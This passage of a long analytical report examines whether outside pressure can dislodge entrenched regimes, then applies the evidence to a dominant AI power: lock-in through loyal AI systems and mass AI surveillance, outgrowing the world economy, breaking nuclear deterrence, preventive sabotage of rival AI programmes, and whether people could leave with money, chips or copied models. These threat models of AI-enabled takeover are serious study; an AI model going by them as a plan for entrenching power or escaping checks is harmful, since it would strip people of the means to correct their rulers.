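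A veto held by one man therefore seems easier to dislodge from outside than one held by an organisation. But when a dictator falls, his powers may only pass to the officer who overthrew him. Studies that measure democracy instead of the leader's survival have reached different results. Dursun Peksen and Cooper Drury (2010) found that sanctions tended to make their targets less democratic, as rulers under pressure cracked down. Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman (2015) studied sanctions between 1990 and 2010 that came with an explicit demand for democracy, and found that levels of democracy tended to rise under them. The two findings are compatible, since many sanctions are imposed for other purposes and give a ruler no reason to relax his control.

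### Losing a war

Defeat in war threatens a ruler more than sanctions do. In *War and the Fate of Regimes* (1992), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller studied the states that fought international wars between 1816 and 1975. Regimes that lost were more likely to be violently overthrown afterwards than regimes that won. The risk was higher for losers that had started the war, and it rose with the number of lives lost.

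However, a ruler can survive defeat. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and lost them to Britain in June. Its president left office within days, and Argentina had an elected government by the end of the following year, though British troops never reached Buenos Aires. Saddam Hussein suffered a much heavier defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, but he put down the uprisings that followed and ruled for another twelve years, until an American-led invasion removed him.

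The outcomes differed partly because of who was left to act against the ruler. Argentina's generals could replace their president, and when the generals had discredited themselves too, the political parties were ready to take over. Hussein had spent decades making sure that Iraq had no such people. A comparison of two countries chosen after the event can only suggest an explanation, but this one fits Escribà-Folch and Wright's point that outside pressure works through people on the inside. It also shows the limits of that point, because Hussein was a personal dictator, the type they found most vulnerable to sanctions.

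### Regime change by foreign powers

When defeat does not bring down a government, the victor can remove it. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) examines whether democracy followed seventy foreign-imposed regime changes in the twentieth century. It includes only cases in which one state's government forced out the effective leader of another state that remained formally sovereign afterwards.

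In one cross-country study, foreign interventions that only installed a new leader did not generally lead to democracy, even when the intervening state was itself a democracy. Interventions that also tried to build democratic institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, tended to succeed only in countries that were already fairly rich, had a homogeneous population and had some earlier experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan met all three conditions.

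Selection effects also complicate this research. If powerful states mostly invade poor and divided countries, these interventions will look useless even if they do some good. To account for this, Monten and Downes matched each country that had an intervention with similar countries that did not. Interventions that built institutions were followed by significantly more democracy before matching, but the relationship was much weaker afterward. Chance alone could produce a relationship that strong up to one time in ten.

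Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, accepts that the matched results deserve more weight but questions the choice of cases. The definition leaves out interventions that changed a regime without removing its leader. In El Salvador in the 1980s, for example, the United States supported an authoritarian ally while pushing it towards competitive elections. The definition also leaves out peace settlements that foreign troops helped enforce, such as the Dayton Accords in Bosnia. Adding these cases might make intervention look better, while adding failed attempts to overthrow a government would make it look worse. Peceny suspects the two would roughly cancel out but says nobody can be sure. Nomikos, Downes and Monten (2013), in *Correspondence*, continued the argument over the findings in the journal that had published them.

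Establishing democracy is also a stricter test of success than removing a veto holder. The 2003 invasion of Iraq ended the Baath Party's 35-year monopoly on power, though it did not produce a stable democracy. An outsider who only wants to break one group's hold on the rules will succeed more often than Monten and Downes's results suggest.

But Alexander Downes found in *Catastrophic Success* (2021) that foreign-imposed regime change makes civil war more likely and that the new leaders often lose power violently. One reason is that an invasion can break up the defeated army and leave thousands of armed men without work or pay, as happened in Iraq. Another is that the new leader has to please both the foreign power that installed him and his own people, who usually want different things. Goran Peic and Dan Reiter (2011) found that civil war was most likely when the intervener changed the political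 institutions as well as the leader, or when a war had wrecked the state's ability to govern.

Interveners often fail to get even a friendly government. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target state more often than it improves them.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2025 and 2026

Two recent interventions removed a leader and, at least at first, left the rules in place.

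The United States banned most dealings with Venezuela's state oil company in January 2019, hoping to drive out President Nicolás Maduro. He stayed in office until 3 January 2026, when American forces seized him in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days on the orders of the country's highest court. Within weeks the legislature, still controlled by the ruling party, passed a law giving private companies a larger role in the oil industry, as the United States wanted. Force thus replaced the leader and quickly changed policy, but the party that had blocked a change of government for years stayed in power.

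In Iran, the supreme leader, a senior cleric, has the final say over the elected government. Israel bombed the country for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined in by striking three nuclear sites, but the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, survived.

In September 2025 the UN's old sanctions on Iran came back into force under an unusual rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Once a party to the agreement complained that Iran was not complying, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. All five permanent members had been willing to accept the rule when it was written. Russia and China rejected the result and said the sanctions had no legal force.

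On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli air strikes killed Khamenei, who held the veto. The following month the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader under the constitution, chose his son Mojtaba, who inherited the veto.

Monten and Downes would class both interventions as replacing a leader without building new institutions, a type they found rarely leads to democracy. However, their study measures results over years, and a weakened government can still fall or reform later.

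### Slumps and droughts

No government controls the weather, so researchers can use it to study economic pressure separately from the motives behind sanctions. Paul Burke and Andrew Leigh, in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (2010), used rainfall, temperature and commodity prices to isolate changes in growth that politics had not caused. In 154 countries between 1950 and 2007, slower growth made a move towards democracy more likely in the short run. Slumps caused by bad weather seemed to have the most effect on its timing.

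In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011), Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone estimate that a temporary 1% fall in income in sub-Saharan Africa raises the probability of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. A drought that cost a country 5% of its income would raise it by about 6.5 points, a large effect because transitions are rare in any given year.

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) offers an explanation for why a passing shock can change lasting rules. In a slump, people have less to lose by revolting, so the ruler has to offer them something. Because the pressure is temporary, a promise of lower taxes or cheaper food will not satisfy them. They know the ruler can break it when the harvest recovers. Giving them the vote is more convincing because it is harder to take back.

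Later research supports parts of this theory. Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon (2016) found that droughts in sub-Saharan Africa led to riots and that riots led rulers to make democratic concessions, which is the mechanism the theory relies on. Acemoglu and Robinson, with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), found that output typically dips before a country becomes democratic.

Manuel Barron, Edward Miguel and Shanker Satyanath (2014) re-examined the African evidence and questioned how robust the link is. Rain is also an imperfect natural experiment, because it floods roads and keeps protesters indoors as well as changing incomes. Jonathan Mellon reviewed the studies that use weather in this way and listed nearly 200 other things it might affect. Heather Sarsons (2015) found that low rainfall was still followed by riots in Indian districts downstream of dams, where irrigation makes incomes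 depend much less on rain, so something other than lost income must have contributed to the riots.

Slumps can also destroy democracies. John Londregan and Keith Poole (1990) found that poverty and slow growth make coups more likely, and the Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power. A shock weakens whoever is in charge, and the outcome depends on who is ready to take advantage of it.

### Stronger outsiders and weaker targets

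In almost all these cases, the outsiders were at least as strong as the government they were pressing. In the regime-change cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the countries imposing sanctions were on average far larger than their targets and accounted for roughly 40% of the targets' trade, but they succeeded less than a third of the time. When the target is larger than the sanctioning country, Hufbauer and colleagues expect sanctions to fail unless the sanctioning country cares far more about the outcome than the target does.

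The 1973 oil embargo is one of the few cases in which weaker states pressed a superpower. Arab exporters cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands to make them change their policies towards Israel. The embargo did major economic damage and appeared as a success on the original list, but Pape found that neither country had made any concession.

Britain and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, backed down in 1956 when they called off their invasion of Egypt. Hufbauer and colleagues credit American economic pressure, while Pape credits a Soviet threat of nuclear attack. In both explanations, a superpower put pressure on two countries that were no longer superpowers.

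The studies of war and regime change have the same limitation, because a state can remove another state's government only if it can defeat or frighten that government. The weather studies do not involve a foreign power, but Brückner and Ciccone's evidence comes from poor countries where many people live by farming and a failed harvest can bring protesters into the streets. It is weak evidence about a ruler whose revenue does not depend on the harvest and whose police do not need to be paid.

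No target in any of these datasets had a decisive strategic advantage, so the success rates don't apply directly to a first mover that has one. If a target's strength matters as much as these studies suggest, the rates are probably too high for that case.

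## Models and expert argument: could any outsider force a dominant AI power to change?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to dominate the world, so a state could have one and still leave everyone else alone. People who argue about whether outsiders could restrain a leading AI power often have different worlds in mind:

- One power has a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody can threaten it.
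- One power leads in AI, but its rivals have nuclear weapons that it cannot reliably destroy.
- Several powers hold their own territory under defence dominance. They are rivals, but none can overthrow another.

An invasion like the one that ended the Japanese army's veto looks infeasible in all three worlds. They differ in whether outsiders could still inflict losses on the dominant power, withhold trade or show people an alternative.

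### An institution without rivals

*AGI and Lock-in* describes the first of these worlds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign intervention among the main reasons past governments fell. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. Like Caplan, they point out that a world government would have no foreigners to fear. They also list the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and argue that AI could weaken each.

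*AGI and Lock-in* then considers an institution that is already dominant, can produce as many loyal AI systems as it likes and wants to keep its power. According to the paper, it would have to stop others from building a rival or leaving for space, and prevent weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once. It might not need to censor ideas, because the people who held them would have no way to threaten it.

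At the extreme, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If it fell a hundredfold, the surveillance would cost $7 trillion a year, which a much richer world could easily afford. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think far less surveillance would be enough.

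Natural shocks would also do much less to weaken a dominant AI power. A plague like the Black Death makes workers scarce, but it does not kill AI systems. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could block out the sun for years, but an institution with nuclear power or enough stored energy could keep running until the sky cleared. The main acknowledged uncertainty is computer security, since one successful hack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

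Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain convincingly how a dominant institution could stay dominant if somebody has worked out how to make AI reliably loyal. They either assume the institution's dominance or suppose that most of the world's powers agreed to create it, rather than explaining how it would defeat its rivals.

A dominant power could start with temporary control and then extend it. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. Outsiders might therefore have to act during the first ten years, when the government's hold on power still looked temporary.

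### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, without having to attack anyone or break any international norm. Tom Davidson examined this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

If two economies both grow by 2% a year, the larger one keeps the same share of their combined output. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He models this as

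Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose k = 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The leader grows at 2% a year at first and the follower at 1%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
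|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

Most of the change comes in the last few years. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it must break down before then. Davidson's argument requires only that growth becomes very fast for a while, with output doubling at least every couple of years. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth nearly that much.

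If he is right, economic pressure on the leader would become almost useless. By year 49, a boycott would deprive the leader of trade with an economy one-fiftieth its size. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions aimed at regime change usually failed even when those imposing them had far more trade to cut off.

### Partners and suppliers

One of Davidson's objections to his own model is that countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so a country has to outgrow whole trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it grew separately while all other countries traded together, it would start with an output of 1 against their 3. With the same k, after 30 years the rest of the world would produce 30 and the United States about 1.4, so the American share would have fallen from 25% to less than 5%.

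A country therefore needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest on its own. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives roughly this figure.) China might do the same if it led in AI. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

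No country makes everything it needs, however. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other places. Davidson replies that a leader could decouple gradually or accept a short slump. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would stay the same. But a leader that relied on one foreign supplier for its chips could lose much more than its rivals, which would give the supplier's government leverage until the leader could replace that supplier.

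A coalition that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent that some of its members could use against the rest. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

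### Copying the leader

Copying is the objection Davidson takes most seriously. Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions without making them, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States. Changing his model so that copying lets the follower grow 90% as fast as the leader would lower the leader's share in year 49 from 98% to about 75%.

The leader could try to stop others from copying it, but its own companies would probably resist. Suppose the United States leads in AI. Most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so American companies would earn a lot by selling AI to manufacturers in Germany, for example. The AI would show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer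 for a time.

Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that an ordinary democracy would make that effort on its own. A small group that had seized power might, and so might an American-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states. A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the world. In his example, a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. He first estimated that each doubling would take about a year, but later came to think doublings could be faster.

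Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that copying might not matter because it happens at human speed. A foreign company needs months or years to buy a new product, take it apart and make its own version. If the leader's AI does research 100 times faster than people, the product will be obsolete long before the copy is ready. Spying would also become harder once no human employee knew the important secrets. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead could be enough even for a small country, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

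Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, which would speed up their copying. But he accepted that an AI six months behind might be too slow when progress is at its fastest. Followers can get equally good AI in time to use it if software progress slows during the years it takes to build robots and factories, but they may not if software and industry accelerate together.

Under Kokotajlo's own proviso, a small country's lead in software would not at first protect it from a blockade or an invasion. The United States or China would be much harder to blockade, and both have nuclear weapons.

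### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Davidson deliberately leaves war out of the model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that nuclear weapons would probably limit what even a country far ahead in AI could do to its rivals.

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive it to devastate the attacker, an ability that strategists call a secure second strike. To defeat that ability, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the weapons at once, stop the order to fire from getting through, or shoot down whatever the state launched.

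Destroying a country's nuclear submarines, intercepting its missiles and cutting its military communications are all very difficult. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, at least one survives about 10% of the time. Missile defence is also expensive. Winter-Levy says that the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Cutting communications might not be enough, because British submarine commanders carry sealed letters that may tell them to retaliate if their country has been destroyed.

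Even without equally good AI, the defender can make its mobile launchers harder to find by building decoys, hanging netting over roads and moving the launchers more often. The attacker cannot rehearse the strike, so a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on an AI system that had never been tested in a real attack.

The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He complains that in debates about AI, one side can keep inventing new powers for the machine, and he suggests some limits. For example, no AI can predict a general's private coin toss, so a defender can make some of its choices unpredictable. He thinks a state without advanced AI would still be too dangerous to invade if it could destroy some of the attacker's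 cities.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy are less confident about a very rapid advance in AI. If a country's abilities improved faster than its rivals could adapt, an attack might look possible for a time. Its rivals might not notice the improvement, because better analysis of existing satellite pictures and intercepted messages leaves no visible trace. But Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect military institutions to change much more slowly than the technology, since officers would still need to test new systems and rewrite their plans.

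Strategists also disagree about how perfect an attack would have to be. Most academics think that if even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the other 90% would hardly matter. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, because losing two cities is seen as very different from losing twenty. If that is right, AI could give the leader more bargaining power well before it could disarm anyone.

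### Cheaper weapons

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has survived mainly because breaking it costs too much. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million. The defender then has to spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends, and falls behind. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the rival would have to spend $10 for every $1 the defender spends.

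He thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s because so much of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from office work. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and development made up 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. The rest went to making and launching rockets. A country with much better AI could therefore build satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and thousands of interceptors for any missiles that survived.

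Pimpale's figures support a smaller saving than his example needs. Even if AI made all research, development, administration and sales free, the companies would still have to pay for production, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, production would also have to become about 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect this, such as navigation sensors that sell for over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But his example makes the interceptor a hundred times cheaper, while the article predicts a fall of about ten times. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

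A nuclear counterforce capability would also take time to build. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI. He envisages up to about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which rivals would find hard to miss. They could build more missiles and submarines, put their forces on higher alert or try to slow the leader's AI programme. Pimpale expects the leader to respond to each countermeasure faster than its rivals could invent new ones, but he accepts that even unlimited intelligence would not remove the delays of physical experiments.

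The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how large a lead would become and how long it would last. Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the stronger case if AI improves gradually, because an attacker has to succeed at everything at once and the defender has many cheap countermeasures. Pimpale's scenario becomes more plausible if one country stays far ahead for several years. He suggests that the leader might not even have to fight, because a rival that believed it had lost its deterrent could give in.

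### Safe from conquest, but unable to interfere

If nuclear deterrence survives, the leading AI power cannot simply take over its rivals. But nuclear weapons also protect the leader. The United States and China, the countries most likely to lead in AI, both have them, so nobody could invade either country to remove a veto holder.

Winter-Levy says that the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends less on strength than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over anything Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it give up what it most wants to keep. What rulers most want to keep is usually their hold on power, so a leading AI power would take its greatest risks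 to resist outsiders who demanded that it change its constitution.

Defence dominance could extend this protection to countries without nuclear weapons. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches once favoured the defender too, but new weapons eventually overcame them. He thinks advanced technology might make the defender's advantage permanent, especially once people settle other star systems.

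Under defence dominance, a badly run state would be safer than it has ever been. Rivals could not remove it however poor it became, whereas Caplan thought a closed state might eventually fall so far behind that they could. Other countries could still refuse to trade with it, and its people might still envy their neighbours. But if AI systems did the work and enforced the constitution, the government would need foreign goods and willing officials much less than East Germany or South Africa did. A world with several powers leaves more room for people to live under different rules, but does not give any of those powers a way to change the rules elsewhere.

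### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, but it did not use those four years to disarm the Soviet Union or take control of the world.

Winter-Levy attributes this partly to restraint. American leaders did not believe the public would accept a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war. Some prominent people wanted more pressure, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening war if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy.

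The American government tried to get that control by agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and no country could have used a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, although it had no bomb of its own. The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade, though it may have discouraged the Soviet Union from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city.

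The United States also had less power than one might expect from a nuclear monopoly. It had only 9 atomic bombs at the end of June 1946 and 13 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon reviewed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

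The precedent is weak evidence that a country with a decisive strategic advantage would hold back, because the United States probably did not have one. Unlike the bomb, loyal AI systems could in principle police conquered territory. A lead in AI might also help the leader extend that lead. And a different government might have been less restrained than Truman's.

The American nuclear monopoly is better evidence about how hard it is to judge and protect a lead. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design, which spies including the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month.

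### Stopping a bid for dominance

Rivals who expected to become powerless might act before that happened. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of Scale AI) based a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on this idea. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe it as a system in which rivals meet any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. States that expect sabotage have little reason to make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position.

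Whether a rival would carry out the threat depends on how suddenly AI improves. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), compares two cases. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead could quickly become decisive, it might lose everything by waiting. Suppose a country that sabotaged its rival would lose 40 units through retaliation and reduced trade. It would wait if falling behind meant losing only 10, but act if it meant losing 90. With a 50% chance of each, the expected loss from waiting is 50, so it would act despite an even chance that it had nothing serious to fear.

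Critics find the proposal dangerous partly because a country would have to guess how close a rival's AI was to giving it dominance, whereas everyone can see a nuclear attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even when they are wrong. Fearon thinks that panic is a greater danger than a decisive lead. If nuclear deterrence would survive AI, a country could start a war to prevent dominance that its rival was never going to achieve.

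Inspection could help in principle. Fujimoto and Benz cite a case from nuclear arms control in which inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical by measuring the neutrons they emitted. They know of no comparable test for whether an AI system is dangerous. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is more hopeful about checking how countries use large stocks of advanced chips, because few companies make the chips and each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second. But Pimpale points out that a treaty would have to offer the leader something in return for giving up its advantage.

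Sabotage would also become less effective over time. A leader could hide, spread out or better protect its most important facilities, and Pimpale notes that the decisive systems might already exist by the time rivals acted. Mueller adds that a government may struggle to prove who was behind a covert attack. That makes sabotage more tempting and threats of retaliation less credible.

Even if it worked perfectly, this kind of deterrence would prevent an entrenched power from emerging rather than dislodge one. It gives outsiders the most influence when they are still strong enough to be a threat, which is also when they know least about whether they need to act.

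### How large the leads are

Measured leads in AI are still short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about 4 to 8 months behind the best closed ones.

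The leading American companies are closer to one another than that. Pimpale suspects this is largely because researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. The gaps could widen if governments began to treat AI research as a military secret. He also thinks China could overtake the United States, especially if progress takes longer than expected, because China has more industrial capacity for making chips and powering data centres.

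These gaps are between models that companies have released, so they leave out any that the leaders keep to themselves. They also do not measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers.

A seven-month lead would be a much larger advantage if AI were improving faster. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every four months, the leader is about 3.4 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 128 times. Kokotajlo makes the same point by imagining research that runs 100 times faster. Six months of such research would equal 50 years at the present pace, and an army with technology 50 years ahead of its opponent's has usually been hard to resist.

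The gap might not stay at seven months. Faster progress could help followers copy more quickly or help leaders pull away. The leader would also have to turn its better AI into factories and weapons before the others caught up. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, so that a decade brings a century of progress. A navy's submarines could then become obsolete before it finished building them. But a government that took three years to build what its AI had designed would gain little from a seven-month lead unless the lead grew in the meantime.

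## Models and expert argument: could people still leave?

Even if no rival could force a leading AI power to change, its people might still be able to leave, though their leaving might not push the ruler to reform. Emigration put pressure on East Germany in 1989 because people could cross through Hungary and the state needed the people it was losing. A ruler whose economy and police run on AI might not need the people who leave, and so could open every border and still have no reason to reform.

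### A ruler with no use for the leavers

East Germany built the Wall because it was running out of workers, and eastern Europe's lords bound their peasants to the land for a similar reason. If AI systems had done the work, neither would have lost much when someone left, so neither would have had much reason to lock people in. Leaving would then be easy but would put no pressure on those in power, as in the earlier worked example of a ruler who barely needs their people.

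Leaving would still be worth a great deal to the people who got out, even if it made protest harder for those who stayed.

*AGI and Lock-in* extends this argument to other kinds of refusal. If loyal AI systems do everything an institution needs, the rest of the population can harm it only by attacking it, not by doing nothing. Strikes would then lose the force they had in South Africa. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that an institution safe from revolution could still let people change it by voting, depending on what its founders had wanted.

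A few departures would still matter. The ruler would want to stop an engineer who knows how the enforcement systems work, or a group with enough money and chips to build a rival, even if it let everyone else go. Miller and Peters's study of emigration policy suggests that autocrats already make this distinction. An open border in an AI-run state might only mean that the ruler considered the people crossing it harmless.

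### Another country

The simplest way to leave is to move to another state. Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, supports open borders and opposes world government so that people can do this. One voter almost never changes the result of an election, but a person who moves to another country is certain to live under different laws, and so has a better reason to learn what those laws are. Nobody could move away from a world government that became corrupt or oppressive.

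Somin also worries that a democratic world government would not stay democratic. He supposes a 1% chance each year that it becomes a dictatorship, and puts the risk over a century at 37%. But 37% is the chance that it stays democratic (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), so the risk of dictatorship is 63%. His error understates his case, although the 1% is only an illustration.

One reply is that a world government could be a federation, with different laws in different places. In a later version for the Cato Institute, Somin accepts that a federation might even make moving easier by removing countries' current barriers to immigrants. He doubts this would last. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises, and many governments restrict movement within their own borders.

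A federation could also guarantee its members the right to secede. The Soviet constitution of 1977 did so, but when Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Moscow passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote and a wait of up to five years. It then cut off Lithuania's oil and, in January 1991, sent in troops. Britain left the European Union in 2020 under a similar guarantee without any fighting, but the Union had no army to stop it.

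AI enforcement might make such a guarantee more reliable. A constitution could instruct the systems that police a federation to protect any member that votes to leave, and no leader could then order them to do otherwise. The founders would have to include this instruction before anyone had sole control of the systems, because a ruler who already had that control would have little reason to add it.

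In a world of several powers, people could leave for other countries, but those countries might not want them. Brandenburg-Prussia welcomed French Protestants for their skills, but if AI does most of the work, migrants will bring much less that a government needs. Some states would still gain from taking people in, because a defector may know military secrets and every arrival embarrasses the country they left. A rich AI economy could also support newcomers cheaply, so the number of places might depend more on goodwill and rivalry between states than on the demand for workers.

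### Money, chips and copied models

Montesquieu's merchants could protect their wealth by sending it abroad, and investors today can do this in seconds. But the money has to buy something useful there. If the leading AI power controls the best chips and does not export them, wealth sent abroad will grow more slowly than wealth kept at home.

Suppose that capital grows by 30% a year inside the leading country and by 5% outside. After ten years, $1 million would be worth $13.8 million inside and $1.6 million outside. The ruler could take up to 88% of the larger sum before the owner would have been better off leaving. Adam Smith's owner of capital could escape a burdensome tax because he could earn a similar return elsewhere.

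Governments can also agree among themselves to limit capital's choices. Somin's example is the 15% minimum tax on multinational companies proposed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries. He doubted it would succeed without a powerful international body to impose it. Dozens of countries have since adopted it, but in 2025 the G7 group of large economies agreed that multinationals based in the United States, the strongest country, would be exempt from parts of it that still applied to others.

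Computing is harder to move than money. A company can ship its chips abroad, but not its data centres or power stations. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers have got some through, but it is hard to hide enough of them to fill a large data centre.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests building up more of the chip industry in democracies outside the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already supply essential parts of it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building factories in Germany and Japan, but not for its most advanced chips. If those countries could make the best chips and had data centres to put them in, companies that wanted to leave the United States would have somewhere to go. This would put pressure on a government that relied on private companies for its AI, but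 much less on one that had its own chips and models.

A trained model is much easier to move, because it is a file that anyone can copy. The best openly released models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones, so people who left could take a capable AI with them. Davidson, writing for Forethought, points out that a company that sells access to its AI also lets customers train other models on its answers. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each problem. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

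A copied model is of limited use to people who want to leave. Without enough chips, they could run only a few copies, while the state they had left might run millions. A model taken from an AI-enforced state might also still act to uphold that state's constitution, so they would have to retrain it and make sure the retraining had worked.

Data centres may eventually move into orbit, where sunlight is stronger and nearly constant. In Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, Davidson and the physicist Avi Parrack discuss why this depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less. One reader thought there was less than a 5% chance of that by 2032. Even if it happens, governments will still have power over computing in orbit, because the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and the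 satellite's owners need a rocket to launch it.

### Closing space

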